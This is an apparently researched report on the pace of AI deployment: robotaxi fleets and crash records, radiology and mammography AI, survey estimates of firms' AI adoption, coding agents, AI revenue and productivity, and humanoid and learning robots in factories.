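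Waymo operated in 15 American cities by the end of October 2026, up from six metropolitan areas in February (Hong, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, 2026). Bloomberg's estimates for each city add up to at least 3,600 cars (cited in Der letzte Führerscheinneuling, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, 2026). Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in February. In September it gave about 357,000 a week in California alone (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). California has nearly 60% of the estimated fleet, so if cars elsewhere were equally busy, Waymo gave around 600,000 rides a week nationally.

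In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Two smaller companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, each passed 1,000 robotaxis around the start of 2026. Apollo Go had reached 30 cities worldwide by October 2026 (杨, 2026, *百度Q3财报*), but was still only testing in some places, such as London and Hong Kong. Its vehicles drove about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter, less than half the distance Waymo's drove in the second.

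### The crash record

The largest comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo itself. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and three of their crashes had caused a serious injury or a death. Human drivers would have had about 58 such crashes over the same distance. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

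The crash figures for human drivers come from police reports in the same cities. Waymo leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without the last adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The adjustment doesn't affect the figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries.

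The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, ran an independent study. Its researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They found 64 crashes that met this standard in about 50 million driverless miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). That is 1.28 per million miles from 2021 to 2024, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same four cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and that the driverless rate in Austin was slightly higher than the human rate, based on a small sample.

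Waymo's cars didn't use freeways during the IIHS study, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also points out that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are there to get hurt. In California, 48% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard. But an empty car is just as dangerous to a pedestrian as a full one, and Waymo counts seven crashes that injured pedestrians where human drivers would have had about 93.

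Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than American drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet's true rate is λ deaths per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn), and setting that to 5% gives n = 3.0/λ. Waymo is only now reaching 275 million miles, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car.

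Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, told a business summit in November 2026 that the safety record of his robotaxis is about ten times as good as that of human drivers, according to 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC谈自动驾驶* (2026). Outsiders can't check that ratio without knowing which crashes and drivers it compares.

### What held the cars back?

Rare situations explain most of the delay before the first service. Arizona's governor ordered state agencies to support driverless testing in 2015, and Google had plenty of money, so neither permits nor funding explains why it took five years to open a service in quiet, sunny suburbs. A car that handles 99.9% of junctions well makes an excellent demonstration but still fails far too often to work as a taxi. Some situations still cause trouble. Waymo suspended freeway rides for more than two months in 2026 and resumed them only at the end of July.

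The wait for statistical proof of safety can't have delayed the first driverless service, because the service began before that proof existed. Waymo announced its first million driverless miles only in early 2023, and reported that it had by then had two collisions of the kind that people typically report to police (Waymo, 2023). The lack of proof may have slowed expansion, since regulators had little safety evidence until then.

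Permits mattered more in California. The state let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023, nearly three years after the Phoenix opening, although San Francisco is also harder to drive in. The suspension of Cruise shows how badly one crash can set back a company that needs permission to operate. More recently, Waymo's permits have covered more territory than its service. In August 2026 California approved an expansion that covers 18 counties, and Waymo said it would roll out service there gradually.

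Each new city needs maps, depots and testing. Waymo's German launch starts with mapping streets and testing cars with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). But Waymo added nine American cities in about eight months, so this work no longer takes years if a company prepares many cities at once.

Vehicle cost explains today's small fleets better than it explains the late start. According to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026), Waymo has relied on modified Jaguars and is introducing a cheaper van, the Ojai, with about 300 in service in August 2026. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Demand may also limit fleet size. Hubbard found that Waymo's miles in California rose 18%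 from the second quarter to the third while rides fell 3%.

Remote staff are a smaller obstacle than they might seem. Waymo's cars in California needed remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter, about once every 200 miles. If each request took five minutes (an invented figure), the requests would take about 13,500 hours and occupy 28 full-time staff, for about 2,000 cars. Waymo would need more people than that to cover nights and busy periods, but far fewer than one per car.

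### How long has the lag been?

The first driverless service open to the public began in 2020, 15 years after the 2005 desert race, 13 years after the 2007 contest, and five years after the blind passenger's ride in 2015.

Driverless cars are still far from widespread use. Waymo's cars drove about 51 million miles from April to June 2026, or about 205 million a year at that pace. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share is about one mile in 16,000. To reach 10% of American driving, Waymo would have to grow 1,600-fold. That would take nearly 11 years if its mileage doubled every year, and 18 years if it grew 50% a year, the rate at which rides in California grew in the year to September.

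Projections of growth in driverless rides easily go wrong. Waymo's weekly rides grew 25-fold between May 2023 and April 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* extrapolated that growth to a million weekly rides by early 2026. The actual figure in February 2026 was a little over 400,000.

### Radiology after Hinton's advice

In late 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Toronto audience that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. A year later a Stanford team reported that its software detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the radiologists in the study.

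The ten years have now passed. American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology positions in 2025, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015, according to Deena Mousa's 2025 essay for the magazine Works in Progress. The rise is only about 9% after inflation, but even that would be surprising if machines were replacing radiologists. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown 55% since 2016. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

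Part of the explanation is that radiologists do much more than read scans. Mousa cites a study in which they spent 36% of their time reading scans and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans and advising other doctors. If software halved the reading time, it would free 18% of a radiologist's hours, but 4% annual growth in the total workload would use up that saving in about five years.

The early demonstrations were also weaker than they looked. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues tested pneumonia software on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied its training data, and it did significantly worse in three of five comparisons. Most early products checked for a single condition, so a hospital would have needed dozens of them to cover a radiologist's ordinary work.

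### Approval, payment and liability

By mid-2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised about 950 AI devices for radiology. For most of them, the company had to show that its product was substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and it often did so without a trial in patients. Use lagged far behind authorisation. Kevin Wu and colleagues searched American insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found only 16 AI procedures with billing codes, two of which accounted for most of the use. But claims don't cover software that hospitals buy out of their own budgets, and in a 2024 European survey nearly half of radiologists said they used AI.

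Hospitals can adopt imaging software quickly when somebody pays for it. In 1998 the FDA approved an earlier generation of software for marking suspicious spots on mammograms, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for its use in the early 2000s. By 2008 clinics used it on about three-quarters of American mammograms. Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with and without the software and reported in 2015 that it had not made radiologists more accurate, so patients gained little or nothing from it.

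Liability gives hospitals a reason to keep radiologists. The doctor who signs a report is responsible for it, even if software helped. In an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in 2025, mock jurors were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality if an AI had flagged it. A radiologist who knows this may spend extra time on every false alarm, which reduces the time the software saves. Liability is simpler for robotaxis, because a company such as Waymo runs the fleet and is generally responsible for the driving.

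In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic damage without a specialist reading them, and the maker accepted liability for the software's errors. Yet Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 insurance claims for this kind of test in five and a half years, in a country with more than 30 million diabetics. Permission and liability can't be the main obstacles here. A clinic also has to buy a special camera, train someone to use it and earn enough from each test to cover the cost.

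### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence for AI in imaging comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram for risk, and a second radiologist read only the highest-risk mammograms. Interim results had shown that this cut readings by 44%.

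| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms did not increase. Most of the improvement in the bottom row comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, some of which may have been growing too slowly to cause harm. A fall in cancers diagnosed between screenings would be more direct evidence of benefit, because these are often dangerous cancers that screening missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is therefore strong evidence that AI can safely save radiologists' time, but weaker evidence that it saves lives.

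The trial enrolled its first women in April 2021 and took nearly five years to produce an answer. Much of that wait was unavoidable, because researchers had to wait two years after each woman's screening to see which cancers it had missed. The software on sale changed in the meantime.

Screening programmes have adopted AI at different speeds. Denmark's capital region began using it in place of one of its two readers for low-risk mammograms in 2021, without waiting for the Swedish trial's results. In England, the government announced a separate trial with about 700,000 women in 2025. No national programme is known to have replaced all its human readers with software since the Swedish results came out. Doing so would be illegal in the United States, where federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram.

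### Replacing a worker or assisting one

A robotaxi with a safety driver costs more to run than an ordinary taxi, so the business makes sense only without the driver. Developers therefore spent over a decade with almost no income from rides, but each car they add now does a driver's whole job. Imaging companies could start selling early because a radiologist catches many of the software's mistakes. Hospitals still have to pay the radiologist, so the software can be widely used even while hiring of radiologists is at a record high. Imaging software came into use sooner, but driverless cars have replaced more human work, even though they account for only 0.006% of driving.

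These two cases can't establish a typical lag. They are famous partly because the forecasts failed, and both involve deadly mistakes and strict rules, unlike most office work. They also can't cleanly separate the effects of regulation and reliability, since regulators ask for more proof when a technology still makes serious mistakes. A fairer test would be to count how many hospitals now use each AI device that the FDA authorised in a single year, such as 2018, including the devices that nobody bought.

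## How quickly are firms putting today's AI to work?

Several organisations estimate the share of American firms that use AI. For autumn 2025, their published estimates range from about 10% to 78%.

### The Census Bureau's count

Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI every two weeks. It samples about 1.2 million employers outside farming in six rotating groups, so each business gets the question once every 12 weeks. At first the bureau asked whether the business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

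In November 2025 the bureau began asking about use in "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to 17.3%. Goldschlag, of the think tank Economic Innovation Group, gives the example of a firm that uses AI only to automate customer service. Such a firm could fairly have answered no to the old question. The bureau never asked both versions at once, and a government shutdown stopped the survey from 1 October to 13 November, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*. But AI use had been growing by less than half a percentage point a month, so nearly all of the seven-point jump must come from the wording.

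The share reached 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The bureau then changed the question again, and now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", because a presidential order renamed the technology for federal agencies. Willison (2026) wondered in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* whether this would affect the results. It seems to have made little difference so far. The share was 24.2% in the first survey with the new name and 25.0% in the second, which covered the two weeks to 1 November.

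Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison averaged the six surveys to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, as did 33.5% of those with 100 to 249. In every size group below 50 employees, the share was between 21% and 24%.

These figures are enough for a rough estimate of speed, using the same logistic formula as for German robots. If every firm will eventually use AI, the calculation is

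November 2025: ln(0.173 / 0.827) = −1.565

October 2026: ln(0.246 / 0.754) = −1.120

r = (1.565 − 1.120) / 0.88 = 0.51 per year

At that speed, AI takes nearly nine years to spread from 10% to 90% of firms and reaches half of them around the end of 2028. Under the old question, the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% to 10% in two years, which is a speed of 0.53. The two wordings therefore give different shares of firms using AI but similar growth speeds. Robots spread through German factories about a quarter as fast, at a speed of 0.125. If the ceiling for AI is 60% of firms instead of 100%, the climb takes about seven years.

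Those nine years are only the time to first use, and a firm counts as a user if one employee drafted an advertisement with a chatbot last week. The ceiling is a guess. Only about 10% of businesses responded to the survey during the winter of 2025–26, so its estimate of AI use could be wrong if AI users were more or less willing to answer than other firms.

Businesses have become fairly good at predicting their own AI use. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and six months later just over 21% were, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper reported by TechInformed.

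### Why other surveys find so much more

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in four countries and found that 69% of the firms used AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American finance chiefs and found that more than half of their companies had invested in AI. Payment records from Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, show that more than half of its customers paid an AI company in September 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). In surveys of workers, the share using generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 41% in November 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026).

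| Source | Who answers | What counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey, first wording | US employers | AI used to produce goods or services in the last two weeks | September 2025 | about 10% |
| Census survey, second wording | US employers | AI used in any business function in the last two weeks | to 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Currently uses any technology on a list | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% (US 78%) |
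| Baslandze and colleagues | US finance chiefs | Invested in AI during 2025 | November 2025 to January 2026 | more than half |
| FRED Blog | Ramp's business customers | Paid an AI company | September 2026 | more than half |
| Federal Reserve | US workers aged 18 to 64 | Uses generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |

The widest gap is between estimates of 78% and roughly 18% for AI use among American firms around the end of 2025. Firm size can't explain this gap, because even among firms with 250 or more employees, only about 30% told the Census Bureau in early 2026 that they used AI.

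The form of the question probably explains much more. Yotzov and colleagues showed executives a list that included text generation, visual content creation, machine learning for data, robotics and autonomous vehicles. Seeing "text generation" on a list may remind an executive of the marketing team's chatbot, which a plain question about AI might not. The question also had no two-week limit, and the list included some machines that a firm might not call AI. Only 41% of the firms reported using language models to generate text.

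Asking about more technologies and uses can raise measured AI adoption considerably, even among the same respondents. A 2021 Census Bureau survey of factories found AI in about 13% of plants when the researchers counted only a narrow set of technologies, and in about 23% when they also counted other technologies and asked about uses such as quality control and maintenance.

The remaining difference may come from who takes part. Central banks recruited most of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues. These executives answer without pay, and their firms may be unusually well run. Ramp's customers have chosen a modern expense system, so they are probably more likely to buy other software too. But the payment data miss free tools and AI features inside other products. The Census series is the best guide to the pace of adoption because the bureau surveys so many firms so often, though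 it probably undercounts firms where anyone uses AI at all.

### How much work does AI do at these firms?

The bureau added detailed questions to its survey between November 2025 and February 2026, and about 117,000 businesses responded. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI. The figure was 32% when weighted by employment, because large firms are more likely to use it. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the employment-weighted share reached 60 to 70%.

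Most firms that used AI had given it a small role. Of all the firms using it, 57% did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing (52%), strategy (45%) and IT (41%). Workers mainly used generative AI to write or edit, search for information and analyse documents. Tabarrok adds that 64% of adopters had changed nothing about their business to use AI, while 15% had built new workflows.

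Augmentation was far more common than automation. According to Bonney and colleagues, 66% of users relied on AI only to augment tasks. In Tabarrok's account of the same survey, 44% of AI-using firms said AI enhanced work an employee already did, and 10% said it performed a task an employee used to do. The figures are consistent if Bonney and colleagues left out users who reported no effect on tasks.

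Tabarrok's 10% comes closest to measuring deployed automation. It is 10% of the 18% of firms that used AI, or about 2% of all American firms. Within this small group, the share that said AI had taken over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years, and the share that said "a moderate number" rose from 13% to 22%.

The effect on jobs was just as small. In the survey, 2.0% of firms said AI had reduced their employment over the previous six months, 2.3% said it had increased it, and the rest reported no change. Two years earlier, the figures were 2.6% and 2.8%. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment over three years, and 89% reported none on productivity. About 70% of the executives used AI themselves, and average use among all the executives, including non-users, was 1.5 hours a week.

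These answers could miss some job losses. A firm that loses orders to a rival with better software will blame the rival or the market, and the Spanish study of robots found that much of the harm fell on competitors. A firm may also not count an unfilled vacancy as an effect of AI. British executives who expected AI to shrink their workforce thought about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people.

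Bonney and colleagues found that firms that used AI in more functions, and had invested more in their operations to do so, were more likely to have cut jobs. After accounting for this, they found no significant link between employees' use of AI for individual tasks and job cuts. This is only a correlation, and firms in trouble may have reorganised and cut jobs for other reasons. But it suggests that the number of employees who use chatbots is a poor predictor of layoffs.

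AI use varies even among people in the same job who do nearly identical work. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they used generative AI for. Four in five occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only one in six had a rate above 70%, and no task reached 70%. For most tasks, fewer than half of the people who did them used AI for them. Better models alone may not close the gap between users and non-users. Bick and colleagues also found that people who start using AI for one purpose tend to extend it to others, so use could deepen for years without further technical progress.

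### What AI could do and what people use it for

In *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of the AI developer Anthropic tried to measure the gap between capability and use directly. They started with an earlier study's ratings of which tasks a language model could make at least twice as fast. They then checked which of these tasks appeared often enough in work-related use of Anthropic's model, Claude, to count, and gave more weight to tasks Claude did by itself than to those where it helped a person. In computer and mathematical occupations, a model could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude's observed use covered only 33%.

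The difference of 61 percentage points is partly deployment lag and partly a product of the method. Observed coverage is too low because it excludes use of rival models. The ratings describe which tasks a model could speed up, but some of those tasks may still need a person for every step. A firm may also have good reasons not to use AI for a feasible task, such as the cost of checking the output or connecting the model to its systems.

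Bick and colleagues object to using chat logs for this purpose. A conversation usually doesn't reveal the user's occupation, so the classifier falls back on generic labels. In one dataset, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were labeled "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations whose official task list includes it. A lawyer editing a contract, for example, may get this label even though the task is drafting a legal document. Bick and colleagues conclude that measures of occupations built from such logs, including Massenkoff and McCrory's, are likely to be inaccurate.

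Their own survey still supports the general finding that there is a large gap between what AI can do and how much people use it. Predictions of what AI could do explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption across occupations, depending on which rating the researchers used. Clerical workers used AI much less than the ratings implied, and the researchers suggest this is because of weaker technical skills and rules about private data. Workers with a lot of autonomy used it more than predicted, perhaps because they didn't need permission.

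### AI in factories

Manufacturers were using AI to predict machine failures and inspect parts before chatbots arrived. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants, of which 22.8% reported using any AI in 2021. Use was shallow here too, at only around 8% on a measure of intensity. By contrast, nearly 65% of plants used older statistical methods to make predictions.

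*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports why the plant managers delayed AI or did without it. Cost was the most common reason (43%), followed by difficulty finding a use for AI (28%), lack of expertise (12%) and employees' attitudes (9%). Only about 1% named uncertainty about regulation or standards. Finance chiefs gave Baslandze and colleagues different reasons in late 2025. Of those at companies that had not invested in AI, 42% considered the technology too immature and 36% said their workforce wasn't trained to use it.

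McElheran and colleagues also tested whether AI produces a productivity J-curve, the dip and later rise that economists expect when a firm reorganises around a new technology. They compared plants that used more AI with plants that used less, allowing for size, industry, other software, management practices and equipment. Plants one standard deviation higher on the study's AI index were 1.33% less productive.

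That comparison could mislead if some unmeasured difference between plants affects both AI use and productivity. The researchers therefore looked at AI use that resulted from a plant having no shortage of AI expertise, which they argue is otherwise mostly unrelated to productivity. This method gave a productivity loss of about 44%, though they caution that the figure applies only to plants whose decision to adopt AI depended on such expertise. A loss that large would put many plants out of business, so the estimate may partly reflect other links between AI expertise and productivity that the method can't remove. The smaller estimate is more believable for an ordinary plant.

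The later rise shows up among early adopters. Younger plants that used more AI had about 2% higher labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2021, and AI-using firms of all ages added staff while manufacturing as a whole shrank. These results exclude businesses that closed, and the data don't record the year each plant adopted AI, so they can't be used to measure how long the dip lasts.

The losses appear to be real rather than the result of flawed accounts. Plants with more AI built up stocks of half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss was associated with dropping effective management routines, such as regular reviews of production problems. An office that drops its old checks when it brings in an AI agent could lose output in a similar way. But this evidence is about machine vision and forecasting in 2021, so we can't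 use it to estimate the size of any dip from today's language models.

### Software development, the fastest case

Programmers adopted AI faster than almost any other profession. In 2021, OpenAI's Codex model solved 29% of a set of short programming problems on its first try. That June, the code-hosting company GitHub released a preview of Copilot, an assistant built on Codex, and put it on general sale a year later. In surveys by the programmers' website Stack Overflow, 44% of respondents were using AI tools in 2023 and 62% in 2024, so majority use came two to three years after the first capable tool.

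In programming, AI faced few of the obstacles it meets elsewhere. Programmers already work with text on a computer, and an assistant can go straight into their editor. Tests catch many mistakes before they do any harm. Programmers are also the people most able to connect a new tool to their own systems, which removes much of the cost of integration.

But the Stack Overflow figures measure augmentation. Simone Daniotti and colleagues estimated in Science in January 2026 that AI wrote about 29% of the new Python functions American programmers posted on GitHub at the end of 2024. They estimated that this increased code contributions by only 3.6%. Writing code is one part of the job, and someone still had to decide what to build and check that it worked.

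Programmers began to delegate whole tasks in 2025, when coding agents that could edit many files and run their own tests went on sale. In February 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that one of these agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, released about a year earlier, wrote 4% of all public code submissions to GitHub. This estimate misses work delegated to other agents and work in private code. It overstates automation, though, because a person may have steered the agent throughout and reviewed the result.

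Programmers' habits changed quickly during 2025, as METR found when it tried to measure how much AI sped up their work. Early that year, it had 16 experienced programmers do tasks with or without AI, assigned at random, and they took 19% longer with it. When METR repeated the experiment later in the year, 30 to 50% of the programmers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The new estimates pointed to a speed-up, but METR considered them unreliable because the missing tasks were probably those where AI helped most.

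It is harder to establish how much programming is now done without a person. OpenAI's figures for its own research staff don't represent programmers in general, because AI developers are the most committed users of AI. In the wider economy, only 13% of the firms that used generative AI told the Census Bureau they used it for coding. But most firms write no software, so programming can change almost completely with little effect on this share.

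### Revenue has grown faster than adoption

AI companies' sales tell a different story from the surveys. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion by July. (Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales scaled up to a full year.)

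Revenue can grow so much faster than adoption because existing customers can spend far more. Suppose a firm pays $20 a month for each of its 20 programmers to use a chatbot, or $4,800 a year. If it switches to agents that cost $1,000 a month per programmer, its annual bill rises to $240,000. The supplier's revenue from the firm has grown fifty-fold, but the firm still counts as one AI user. Similarly, most of the growth in German robot numbers came from plants that already had robots.

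Planned AI spending is very uneven. The median company in Baslandze and colleagues' survey expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, while the average was $8.3 million. The median company had 118 employees, so a typical firm planned to spend about $300 per employee.

Even $100 billion is small next to the value of the work that AI might do. American employers spend roughly $16 trillion a year on pay and benefits, so the two companies' revenue would be about 0.6% of that if it all came from American employers, and much of it comes from consumers and from abroad. AI's work may be worth more than its price, but even if each dollar spent on AI did five dollars' worth of work (an invented ratio), the upper limit would be about 3%. However, revenue that doubled every year would rise sixteen-fold in four years, and a forecaster who looked only at the share of firms using AI would miss most of that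 growth.

### Is AI raising productivity?

Finance chiefs surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues attributed an average productivity gain of 1.8% to AI in 2025. But the changes in revenue and employment that they attributed to AI imply a smaller gain, only about 0.8% in finance and other highly skilled services and 0.4% elsewhere. The researchers think the benefits may take time to turn into sales. Executives may also overestimate the gains, as the programmers in METR's first experiment did when they believed that AI had made them faster.

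The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported even less, an average gain of 0.29% over three years. They expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and the Americans among them expected 2.3%.

Official statistics can't show which of these estimates is right. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That is close to the average since the Second World War and at the low end of the range for the past two years. If AI had added 0.4 percentage points, growth without it would have been 1.7%, which is also ordinary. Productivity growth often changes by more than 0.4 points for reasons unrelated to AI, and a J-curve could hide some of the gains for now.

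The figure rules out very large effects so far. If AI had taken on a tenth of all paid work in the past year and employers had cut hours by the same share without losing output, output per hour would have risen by about 11%.

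## How soon will robots that learn spread through factories and warehouses?

Nearly all the AI use in these surveys happens on computers that firms already owned. Automating a physical task such as packing boxes also requires a robot, and until recently an engineer had to program each robot for each job. Some robots can now learn a job from examples, and manufacturers, most of them Chinese, have begun to build such robots by the tens of thousands. Many are humanoids, which the trade body IFR defines as robots that look human-like and work on their own in places built for people. A robot without legs can still count as a humanoid, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026).

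### Learning a task instead of programming it

A conventional arm repeats programmed movements and relies on fixtures to hold each part in place. A robot that learns typically uses a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and generates the next short stretch of movement. Developers train the model on recordings of robots doing many tasks, and sometimes on video. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) cites a model that Xiaomi trained on more than 100,000 hours of real robot movements.

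A person teaches the model a new job by steering the robot through it by remote control, often hundreds of times or more, and engineers then train the model further on the recordings. The model reacts to what the cameras show, so it can handle parts that lie in slightly different places. On the price ranges given earlier, fixtures, controls and programming make up about 40% of the cost of a conventional installation, so learning could save at most that much. The buyer still needs an arm, a gripper, safety guarding and a connection to other machines.

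*A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes Siemens's trial of a robot that learns at its factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot's two arms had to pick a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable from a pile and tuck it into a cardboard package so that the lid would close flat. The team practised in a laboratory with about 900 demonstrations, then spent roughly two weeks in the factory recording another 2,535, or ten hours' worth. They still needed custom fingertips, extra lighting and fixtures for the box and the bin. They also had to drop the step in which people shake the bag to settle its contents, because the model had no memory and struggled with repeated motions.

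The final success rate "did not meet expectations". In the last two trials, the robot had to empty a bin of 30 bags, with a minute for each attempt. In 65% of the failures, some of the bag's contents ended up on top of the product, and in 23% the robot grabbed several bags at once. The paper doesn't give the success rate, but its percentages fit 13 failures per trial, which would mean a success rate somewhat under 60%. *The Robots Nobody Bought* describes an integrator spending three weeks setting up a conventional robot, so learning doesn't seem to have saved much time here. But floppy, transparent bags are unusually hard to handle, and a conventional robot might not manage them at all.

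### How well do learned robots work outside the laboratory?

Simulated tests make robots that learn look more capable than they are. *TurboVLA* (2026) reports success in 97.6% of 2,000 simulated trials, with a model that runs on one consumer graphics card. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) tested several models on cheap real arms. The models succeeded 70 to 95% of the time at moving a pen, but no more than 10% of the time at sorting objects by colour.

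*Habilis-β* (2026) reports a more useful test, in which real robots worked continuously for an hour. The model π0.5, which Siemens also used, completed 19 tasks and succeeded in 19.6% of its attempts. The developers' own model completed 124 and succeeded in 82.7%. Better demonstrations account for part of the improvement, since they also helped the older models.

Even the better robot needed an intervention every 137 seconds on average, or about 26 an hour. If each intervention took a person 30 seconds (an invented figure), one employee could look after four robots full-time. With π0.5, which needed an intervention every 46 seconds, the same employee would have time for only one.

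Some Chinese factory trials have gone much better, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). Aitu's sewing robots separate pieces of fabric with 97% success and should pay for themselves in an estimated 18 months. PIABOT's G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial, which shows with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.13%, or three errors a shift. That would be good enough for a lot of factory work, if the trial was typical. But companies publicise their best trials, and a single shift can't show how well a robot works when the lighting or the supplier of a part changes.

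Figures on speed are scarce. The package-sorting humanoid mentioned at the start took about four times as long as an average worker. The G2 cut the time to handle a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9, though the 18 seconds could have been a person's time or an earlier robot's. The *Habilis-β* robot took about 29 seconds per completed task. At Siemens, a person steering the robot's arms took about 14 seconds per demonstration on average, and a worker using both hands would presumably be faster.

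### Most humanoids do not work in factories

Counts of humanoids differ widely. For 2025, Robotics & Automation News (2026) reports an IFR count of about 7,000 sales for industrial and professional use and a Counterpoint Research estimate of 16,000 installations of all kinds, over 80% of them in China. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives two worldwide counts, 19,100 and more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432% in a year, with 95% from China.

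Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) breaks its count down by use. The last column is each use's share multiplied by 22,000 robots.

| Use, first half of 2026 | Share of shipments | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research and collecting training data | over 60% | over 13,000 |
| Service and guiding visitors | 19% | 4,200 |
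| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

Another research firm, SAG, says more than 70% of shipments are for "industrial and commercial" uses, and TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* cites this as a sign that robots are moving into workplaces. But "commercial" could include a robot that greets shoppers. An HSBC analyst cited by Nexithon Technologies thinks about half of Chinese demand comes from factories.

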